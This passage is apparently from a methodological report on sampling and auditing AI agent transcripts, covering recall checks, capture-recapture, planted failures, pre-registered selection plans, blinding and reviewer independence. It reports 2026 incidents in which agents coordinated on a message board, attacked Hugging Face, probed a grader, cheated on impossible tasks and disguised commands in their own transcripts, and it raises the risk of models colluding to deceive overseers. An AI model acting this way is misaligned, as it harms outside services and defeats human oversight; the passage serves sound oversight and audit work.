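The last row can be read in two ways, depending on the reviewer's question. The set included the agents that posted 99% of the sampled messages, but the transcripts showed them posting only 93%. Some transcripts ended hours before the agent's last message, and others lost a stretch when a container reset. One agent wrote that it was seeing messages it had sent but could not remember sending. The investigators therefore estimated that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent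 with these estimates.

The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%". When one of 100 sampled messages has an author missing from the set, the 95% interval for the missing share runs up to about 5.4%. Even that would be far lower than in the earlier set, where the author was missing for about 70% of the messages about the attack.

### What the fuller set changed

Some of the changes were basic. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. From the fuller set, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had directed the work of hundreds of others, so they had at first missed one of the main organisers.

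They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace nearly any message to its author, they became more confident that each name usually did. After the second visit, they had known the main types of message but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The fuller set of messages let them see who had written and read each one, sort the messages by project, and reconstruct the larger projects in order, such as the agents' attempts to find out how the automatic grader worked.

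The investigators also discovered on the third visit that agents had disguised commands in their own transcripts. On that visit they both had the fuller set and searched for tampering for the first time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the discovery.

The investigators did not have time to repeat some of their earlier analyses on the new data, including an analysis of 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. The agent that first signed its messages cryptographically was missing from the early set, and they did not have time to look for it in the later one. Readers of such a report need to know which set each finding is based on, and the investigators used footnotes to mark many of the findings they had not updated.

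### How independent the message board was

OpenAI selected the second set of transcripts by searching for the board, and the investigators tested that set with messages from the board. The 99% therefore applies only to agents that used the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the test, so its absence would not lower the 99%. The investigators looked for other channels and found several, including shared files on outside services. Their scans suggested that these channels carried only a small minority of the communication.

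They had treated 1.2 million of the package store's roughly 20 million entries as the message board because those entries began with the two letters agents put at the start of their messages. They also checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher, using a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol had selected. More than 90% of these entries seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks, but they did not look like messages. This was in effect a sample of unflagged entries. If 0.1% of the 18.8 million were messages, the search would have missed 18,800 of them, and a reviewer would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen entries and find no messages to rule that out.

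Sampling messages also gives more weight to agents that post more. The board held about 63,000 messages, excluding files, from roughly 1,200 agents. If another 100 agents had each posted one message and been left out of the transcripts, a random sample of 100 messages would have had an 85% chance of including none of theirs. A team that wants to know what share of the agents its transcripts cover should sample from a list of agent names instead of from messages.

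Other reviewers can use the same test wherever an agent leaves traces outside its own transcript. A company whose agent issues refunds could draw 100 refunds at random from its bank records and look for the run that issued each one. If it also audits those refunds, it can list the wrong ones without relying on its filter, then check how many the filter flagged. The bank records would not show refunds that the agent wrongly refused, because no payment would appear.

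### Comparing two searches

If no separate record exists, reviewers can check the first search by running a second. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one search finds 40 failures and another finds 30, and 20 of them are on both lists. The second search found 20 of the first one's 40, so its recall appears to be about 50%. If its 30 failures are half of the total, there are about 60. The simplest version of the formula is:

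estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ failures on both lists

The statistician Douglas Chapman published a version in 1951 that is less biased when the numbers are small:

estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (failures on both lists + 1) − 1

Here that gives an estimated total of 41 × 31 ÷ 21 − 1, or 59.5 failures. The two searches together found 50 different failures, so they probably missed about ten. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 50 to 70.

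This assumes that the second search is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first search found it. That is rarely true with logs. Suppose that, besides the 60 failures, there are another 50 of a kind that neither search can detect. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 failures with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60, and no other calculation from the two lists could reveal the extra 50.

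Milder forms of the same problem also make the estimate too low. Suppose a second filter in the invented pool catches 80% of loud failures, 20% of quiet ones and none of the unforeseen ones. It finds 350 failures, including about 308 of the 400 that the first filter found. The simple formula gives a total of about 455. The two filters have found 442 between them, so the team would think only about 13 were missing, when 158 are.

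Estimating each kind of failure separately corrects most of this error. The lists share 304 loud failures and four quiet ones, which gives correct totals of 400 loud and 150 quiet. The estimates still leave out the 50 unforeseen failures. In practice, an estimate based on four shared cases would also be very imprecise.

The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when two searches look for different things. A search of only network addresses and a search of only an agent's reasoning may find few of the same failures, even if together they find nearly all of them. If lists of 40 and 30 cases had none in common, the formula would give an estimate of 1,270, which is unusable because the overlap is too small.

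Both lists must contain confirmed cases of the same thing, from the same pool. Otherwise the estimate can be wrong, as it would be for OpenAI's two sets of transcripts. They contained about 285 and 1,196 transcripts and overlapped by roughly 180, so Chapman's formula would give a total of about 1,900, but only about 1,200 agents used the message board. The first search looked for signs of intrusion and the second for use of the board, and neither set was a list of confirmed cases. Anthropic's searches between July and September 2026 don't suit the formula either, because the company enlarged the pool each time and already knew about the earlier incidents.

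Capture-recapture works better for checking human readers, who can read the same runs without seeing each other's verdicts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues of an agent that took food and drink orders, two people agreed that eight of 80 conversations were defective, and seven others that only one of them had caught also turned out to be defective. If all eight were genuine defects, the formula gives a total of 15 or 16, and the two readers had found 15 between them. That is encouraging, but the estimate may be too low, because a subtle defect that one careful reader misses is more likely than others to be missed by a second.

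### Planting known cases

The last way to test a search is to plant failures in the pool and count how many the search finds. If a team plants 20 cases and the search flags 18, its recall for cases of that kind is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 99%. If the team plants 59 and the search finds them all, the team can be 95% confident that recall for that kind is at least 95%. To learn as much from unflagged runs, the team might have to read many thousands, because it would not know which ones contained failures.

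A team can make a planted case by copying a confirmed failure from another pool and changing the names and dates, or by running the agent in a test environment with a deliberate fault. Someone who will not be reading the runs should make and keep the list of planted cases. The cases should go in before the first filter so that they test every stage, including whether tired human readers dismiss a correct flag. Afterwards, the team has to remove them, or they will be counted in the pool's failure rate.

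The cases have to look real, because an AI reviewer may flag a run simply because it detects an edited transcript or an artificial environment. Copies of the failures that a team used to design its filter are also a poor test, since the filter will probably catch them.

The result depends on which kinds of failure the team plants. In the invented pool, a team that planted 30 loud failures and 10 quiet ones would find about 75% of them, and a team that planted 20 of each would find about 54%. Reporting recall separately for each kind, here 95% for loud failures and 13% for quiet ones, is therefore better than reporting a single figure. Even a team that planted loud and quiet failures in their true proportions would measure a recall of 73%, when the filter's real recall is 67%. The difference comes from the 50 unforeseen failures, which nobody could have planted.

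Known failures can serve the same purpose. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned that their search for disguised commands was incomplete when it missed cases they had already seen. Finding every known case is usually weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. Anthropic's widest search found all four of its known incidents, but even if those four had been a random sample of all such incidents, the result would show only that recall was probably at least 47%.

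## Fixing the selection rule before anyone reads

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate only if the team reads the sample it drew and reports all of it. A team that dislikes its first sample can quietly draw another, stop reading once the results suit it, or publish only part of the results. If the team writes down its selection rule before reading anything, others can compare what it did with what it planned.

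### Redrawing, stopping early and partial reporting

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent rarely fails. In the invented pool, where 0.6% of runs are failures, 30% of random samples of 200 contain none. If the company draws five such samples, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one with no failures. It could then report only that sample and say that it read 200 random runs and found nothing wrong. The statement would be true, but readers would not know about the other 800 runs or any failures in them.

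A team can bias its sample without being dishonest. It may redraw because the first sample seems to contain too many runs of one task, without asking whether it would have objected if those runs had shown no problems.

Stopping at a convenient moment can also make an agent look worse than it is. If a reviewer reads random runs until the first failure and then divides one by the number of runs read, the reported rate will average 3.1%, about five times the true rate. Early failures raise the average, since a failure in the tenth run gives an estimate of 10%. In 1945 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction, in which a team that stops at its kth failure, after n runs, estimates the rate as (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1). Stopping at the fifth failure after 900 runs then gives 0.44% instead of 0.56%. The team can use this formula only if it knows that it stopped because of the fifth failure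 and not because the week ended.

A team can also set the rule for a targeted search in advance. For example, it might commit to reading every run since March 1 in which the agent contacted an address outside the company. The team still couldn't use those runs to estimate the failure rate for the whole pool, but readers would know that it hadn't dropped inconvenient cases.

### What to settle in the plan

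1. The pool: which systems and dates it covers, who assembles the list of runs, and what happens if more runs turn up later.
2. The inclusion rule: the search terms, the version of the filter and its threshold, and how the team will treat damaged, repeated and very long runs.
3. The random seed, a number that starts a computer's random number generator. The same seed always gives the same shuffle, so others can check the draw, but a person who can choose the seed can also try several. It is safer to commit to a number that nobody knows yet. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a "randomness beacon" that publishes a new random number every minute.
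4. The strata, and how many runs to read from each.
5. The definition of a failure, including borderline cases.
6. The stopping rule.
7. Who draws the sample, ideally someone who will not read it and did not build the agent.
8. What the team will publish whatever the result, and who may remove material from it.

Someone outside the team should hold a dated copy of the selection plan. The team can still change the plan, as long as it records each change with a date, a reason and whether reading had already begun.

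### Two fixed rules in practice

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that warns when an agent's run is heading for failure. To convert logs from four tests into a common format, they had a language model propose a conversion method for each test after seeing 12 example steps. Within each type of step, they picked examples in the order of their SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. They hashed the run's identifier and the step's position, so the order did not depend on whether the run had failed or how a model had scored it.

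With a rule like this, nobody has to choose a seed, and anyone with the identifiers can repeat the selection. The selection still depended on the order of the training data file, because the 12 steps came from its first 64 runs, and on a requirement that two of the 12 be anomalous. Someone who knows the identifiers in advance can also work out which runs a reviewer will read. Adding a beacon number to the text before hashing it would prevent this.

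The same researchers also fixed definitions before counting. They derived five rules by inspecting failed runs of a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. One rule was that a refund must go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. They then applied the rules to all 359 runs and found violations in 21 of 265 successful runs and 19 of 94 failed ones. The figure for successful runs is more persuasive because the rules came from reading failures, but for the same reason, the count would miss any kind of violation that never makes a run fail.

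For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in 40 Python libraries and had eight models look for them under two prompts, for a total of 4,800 runs. To learn why agents missed bugs, they sampled 20 failures from each of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, which kept the models that failed most from dominating the sample.

A sample of 20 failures gives only a rough estimate for one model. Up to 75% of a model's sampled failures under one prompt came from tests that excluded the inputs that would have triggered the bug. If that 75% was 15 of 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 91%. Averages across models also need to be weighted by each model's total number of failures. If a failure means any run that missed at least one bug, the best of the eight models failed about 99 of its 300 runs under that prompt and the worst failed about 237. Each sampled failure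 would then represent about five failed runs for the best model and 12 for the worst.

Reruns can change the pool after a team has chosen its sample. Jing and colleagues found that an early version of their test software had left backup files readable to the agents, so they reran the affected runs, 8% of the total. The reruns had no detectable effect on the share of bugs found. If a team had sampled 320 failures before such a rerun, and 8% of those came from affected runs, about 26 would no longer be in the final data.

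Replacing those runs makes sense when measuring skill, but in an incident review the originals are worth reading because they show whether an agent opened the files. An incident team should state in its plan whether a repeated run replaces the original, and should normally keep both.

### Hiding information from readers

Even with a fixed sample, a reader's expectations can affect the verdict. Someone who believes a new model is safer may judge its borderline cases more leniently. Blinding means hiding information that might sway a reader, such as the model's name, whether a filter flagged the run, or what an AI reviewer concluded.

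In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured this effect by combining 21 clinical trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. The outcomes were mostly matters of judgment, as is whether an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions.

Blinding works less well on transcripts than on X-rays. A transcript may contain the model's name, and an experienced reader may recognise the model's style. Some information is too useful to hide, such as a task's intended solution, which helped CAISI's AI reviewers recognise cheating. If the team is unsure whether to hide something, the reader can record a verdict without it, then see it and record a second verdict. The number of changed verdicts shows how much the information mattered.

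A team can also use software instead of a reader to label failures. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents fail when their tool definitions are reworded without changing what the tools can do. Software checked each failed attempt against seven kinds of failure in a fixed order and assigned the first that fitted. This treats every model alike and covers every failure, so nobody has to choose which ones to read.

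The order of the checks affects the result. The first four kinds are explicit errors and the last three are silent failures, so an attempt with both counts as an error. Suppose that of 100 failed attempts, 60 hit an error, 70 ended with a silent failure and 30 did both. Checking for errors first gives 60 errors and 40 silent failures, while checking for silent failures first gives 30 errors and 70 silent failures. Fixing the order in advance keeps a team from choosing the more convenient result, but that order may still be misleading.

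### What changed when researchers had to commit in advance

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Seventeen (57%) of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. By the time the other 25 were published, researchers had begun to register that outcome publicly in advance, and only two (8%) of those trials found a significant benefit.

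In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap between ordinary papers and registered reports, which a journal accepts based on the study plan before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of committing in advance. Standard heart treatment also improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help, and psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Still, both gaps are large and in the direction one would expect if researchers had been choosing among their results.

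In incident review, fixing the selection rule in advance could have the opposite effect and increase the number of failures reported. A company reviewing its own model may hope to find none, whereas medical researchers usually hope to find a benefit.

### Who controls the selection

A plan is a weaker safeguard if the organisation under review writes it. In July 2026, Anthropic ran its first search together with Irregular, the partner that had built the misconfigured exercises. Irregular knew the exercises well, but both companies had an interest in the result.

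OpenAI brought in outside investigators but kept much of the control over what they examined. It set the date range, June 26 to July 13. According to Wijk and colleagues, it chose the start because a model first gained administrator access to its package store that day, and the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on that date. These dates make sense for studying that attack, but the investigators weren't allowed to check whether the June access was the first. OpenAI also selected the first transcripts, which left out most of the activity related to the attack.

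The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question is fair, and the investigators largely answered yes, because impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But including it was also likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

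Critics object that the investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't experiment on it. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. If models had been cooperating to deceive their overseers, this method could have failed completely.

The investigators accept much of this but consider the access valuable. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. OpenAI also raised tenfold the limit on how much text they could process with AI, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they reported gaps. The investigators think outside researchers should come in early, while the company is still investigating.

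Companies choose whether to invite outside investigators, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their conduct might discourage companies from doing so again. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell how large the effect was. Agreeing on the scope and publication rules before anyone knows the findings leaves less to negotiate afterwards.

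METR partly did this by publishing its requirements for such investigations on July 28, the day before it agreed on the scope with OpenAI. Readers can therefore see which of its questions were dropped: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR asked for, which readers can compare with the access the investigators had.

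| Access METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main internal model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and no direct access to its data |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

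For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants developers to retrain models without parts of their training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The terms Anthropic announced in September 2026 are broader. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and receive confidential information from Anthropic's employees. The agreement covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. Both sides must agree to any extension, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company then gave METR's researchers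 employee-level access to its internal systems in October.

On November 23, 2026, METR's list of updates contained no report on the four incidents. METR may still have published one by then, because the list also omits its August report on OpenAI.

Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show that wide access doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used far more internal material, which concerned how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help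 competitors.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outside reviewer should negotiate this right before starting, because readers can't allow for missing evidence they don't know about.

### What a fixed rule would miss

Investigators made some of the most important discoveries of 2026 outside any fixed selection rule. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, and OpenAI's investigators came across disguised commands during follow-up work. A plan that stopped experienced readers from pursuing something odd they noticed would make a review worse.

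The plan can let a team read freely alongside the fixed sample, as long as the team reports those finds separately. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random runs from the hypothetical pool and find six failures. One looks strange, so they search for similar runs, read 30 of them and find 12 more failures of the same kind. Engineers and victims need to hear about all 18, so all of them belong in the list of cases, but the estimated failure rate should use only the six from the random sample, which gives 0.6%. Dividing 18 by 1,030 would give 1.7%, nearly three times as high.

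The team can then make the strange kind of failure a pre-specified target. They write a definition and a search for it, and test both on runs that weren't used to discover it. A simple way to have such runs is to set aside half the pool at the start and explore only the other half.

### A sampling plan for the invented pool

This plan assumes that the scheduler started 104,000 runs between March 1 and May 31, 2026, and that 100,000 of them have complete transcripts. The team has time to read about 1,000 transcripts and do some checking.

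| Item | Plan, dated June 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Question | How many of the 100,000 runs contain a failure, and of what kinds? |
| Pool | All 100,000 complete transcripts. List the other 4,000 runs by reason: 1,500 never logged, 1,500 deleted, 1,000 incomplete. |
| Strata | 2,000 runs flagged by the current filter; 98,000 unflagged. |
| Sample | 300 flagged and 700 unflagged runs. Read 50 incomplete transcripts as well and report them separately. |
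| Random order | Add the first NIST beacon number after noon UTC on June 15 to each run's identifier, hash the result with SHA-256, and take the lowest numbers in each group. |
| Who draws | The records manager, who sees identifiers and strata but no transcripts. |
| Failure | The agent stopped with an error, reported success falsely, or did something that its user or operator had not allowed. Readers describe anything else that seems wrong. Count unclear cases separately. |
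| Reading | Shuffle the strata together. Hide the flags, model names, complaints and AI verdicts. A second person reads every suspected failure and 100 other runs; a third settles disagreements. |
| Stopping | Read the whole sample, whatever it shows. Report any continuing harm to the security team at once. Count unreadable runs as unread and do not replace them. |
| Estimate | Count each flagged failure as 6.67 and each unflagged one as 140. Give a 95% interval. |
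| Free reading | 40 hours, with all finds reported separately. |
| Publication | By August 31, whatever the result. The legal department may remove personal data, but the report will describe what it removed. |

On average, this sample would contain about 61 failures, and the standard error of the estimated total would be about 172. The 300/700 split is slightly less precise but gives engineers more failures to study. There is a 24% chance that the 700 unflagged runs contain no failures. In that case, the team would estimate about 400 failures and should add that the filter could have missed up to about 420 more.

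Hashing also makes it easy to handle runs that turn up late. If the team recovers some of the missing runs, it hashes their identifiers the same way and reads those whose numbers fall within the range already sampled. About one in 140 of the recovered unflagged runs would join the sample, and the team would not have to redraw it.

### What a published review should disclose

Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should be able to judge the evidence for themselves instead of trusting the evaluators' judgment. She notes that the Hugging Face report explained its methods but did not include the prompts or the code. A published review should include:

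1. the question, the dated plan and every later change to it;
2. the size of the pool, the dates and systems it covers, who assembled it, and the number of runs left out for each reason;
3. the search terms, filter version, threshold and random seed, in enough detail for someone with the logs to select the same runs;
4. for each stratum, how many runs it held, how many people read, and how many were failures;
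5. the definition of a failure, with examples of cases that only just met it or only just missed it;
6. what the readers could and couldn't see, and how often they disagreed;
7. which AI models read transcripts, with what prompts, and whether any of them had also taken part in the incident;
8. the estimates with their intervals, including an upper limit wherever the count was zero;
9. the cases found outside the plan, and how each one came to light;
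10. who paid for the review, who set its scope, and who could veto or edit the report;
11. what the reviewers asked for and did not get, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.
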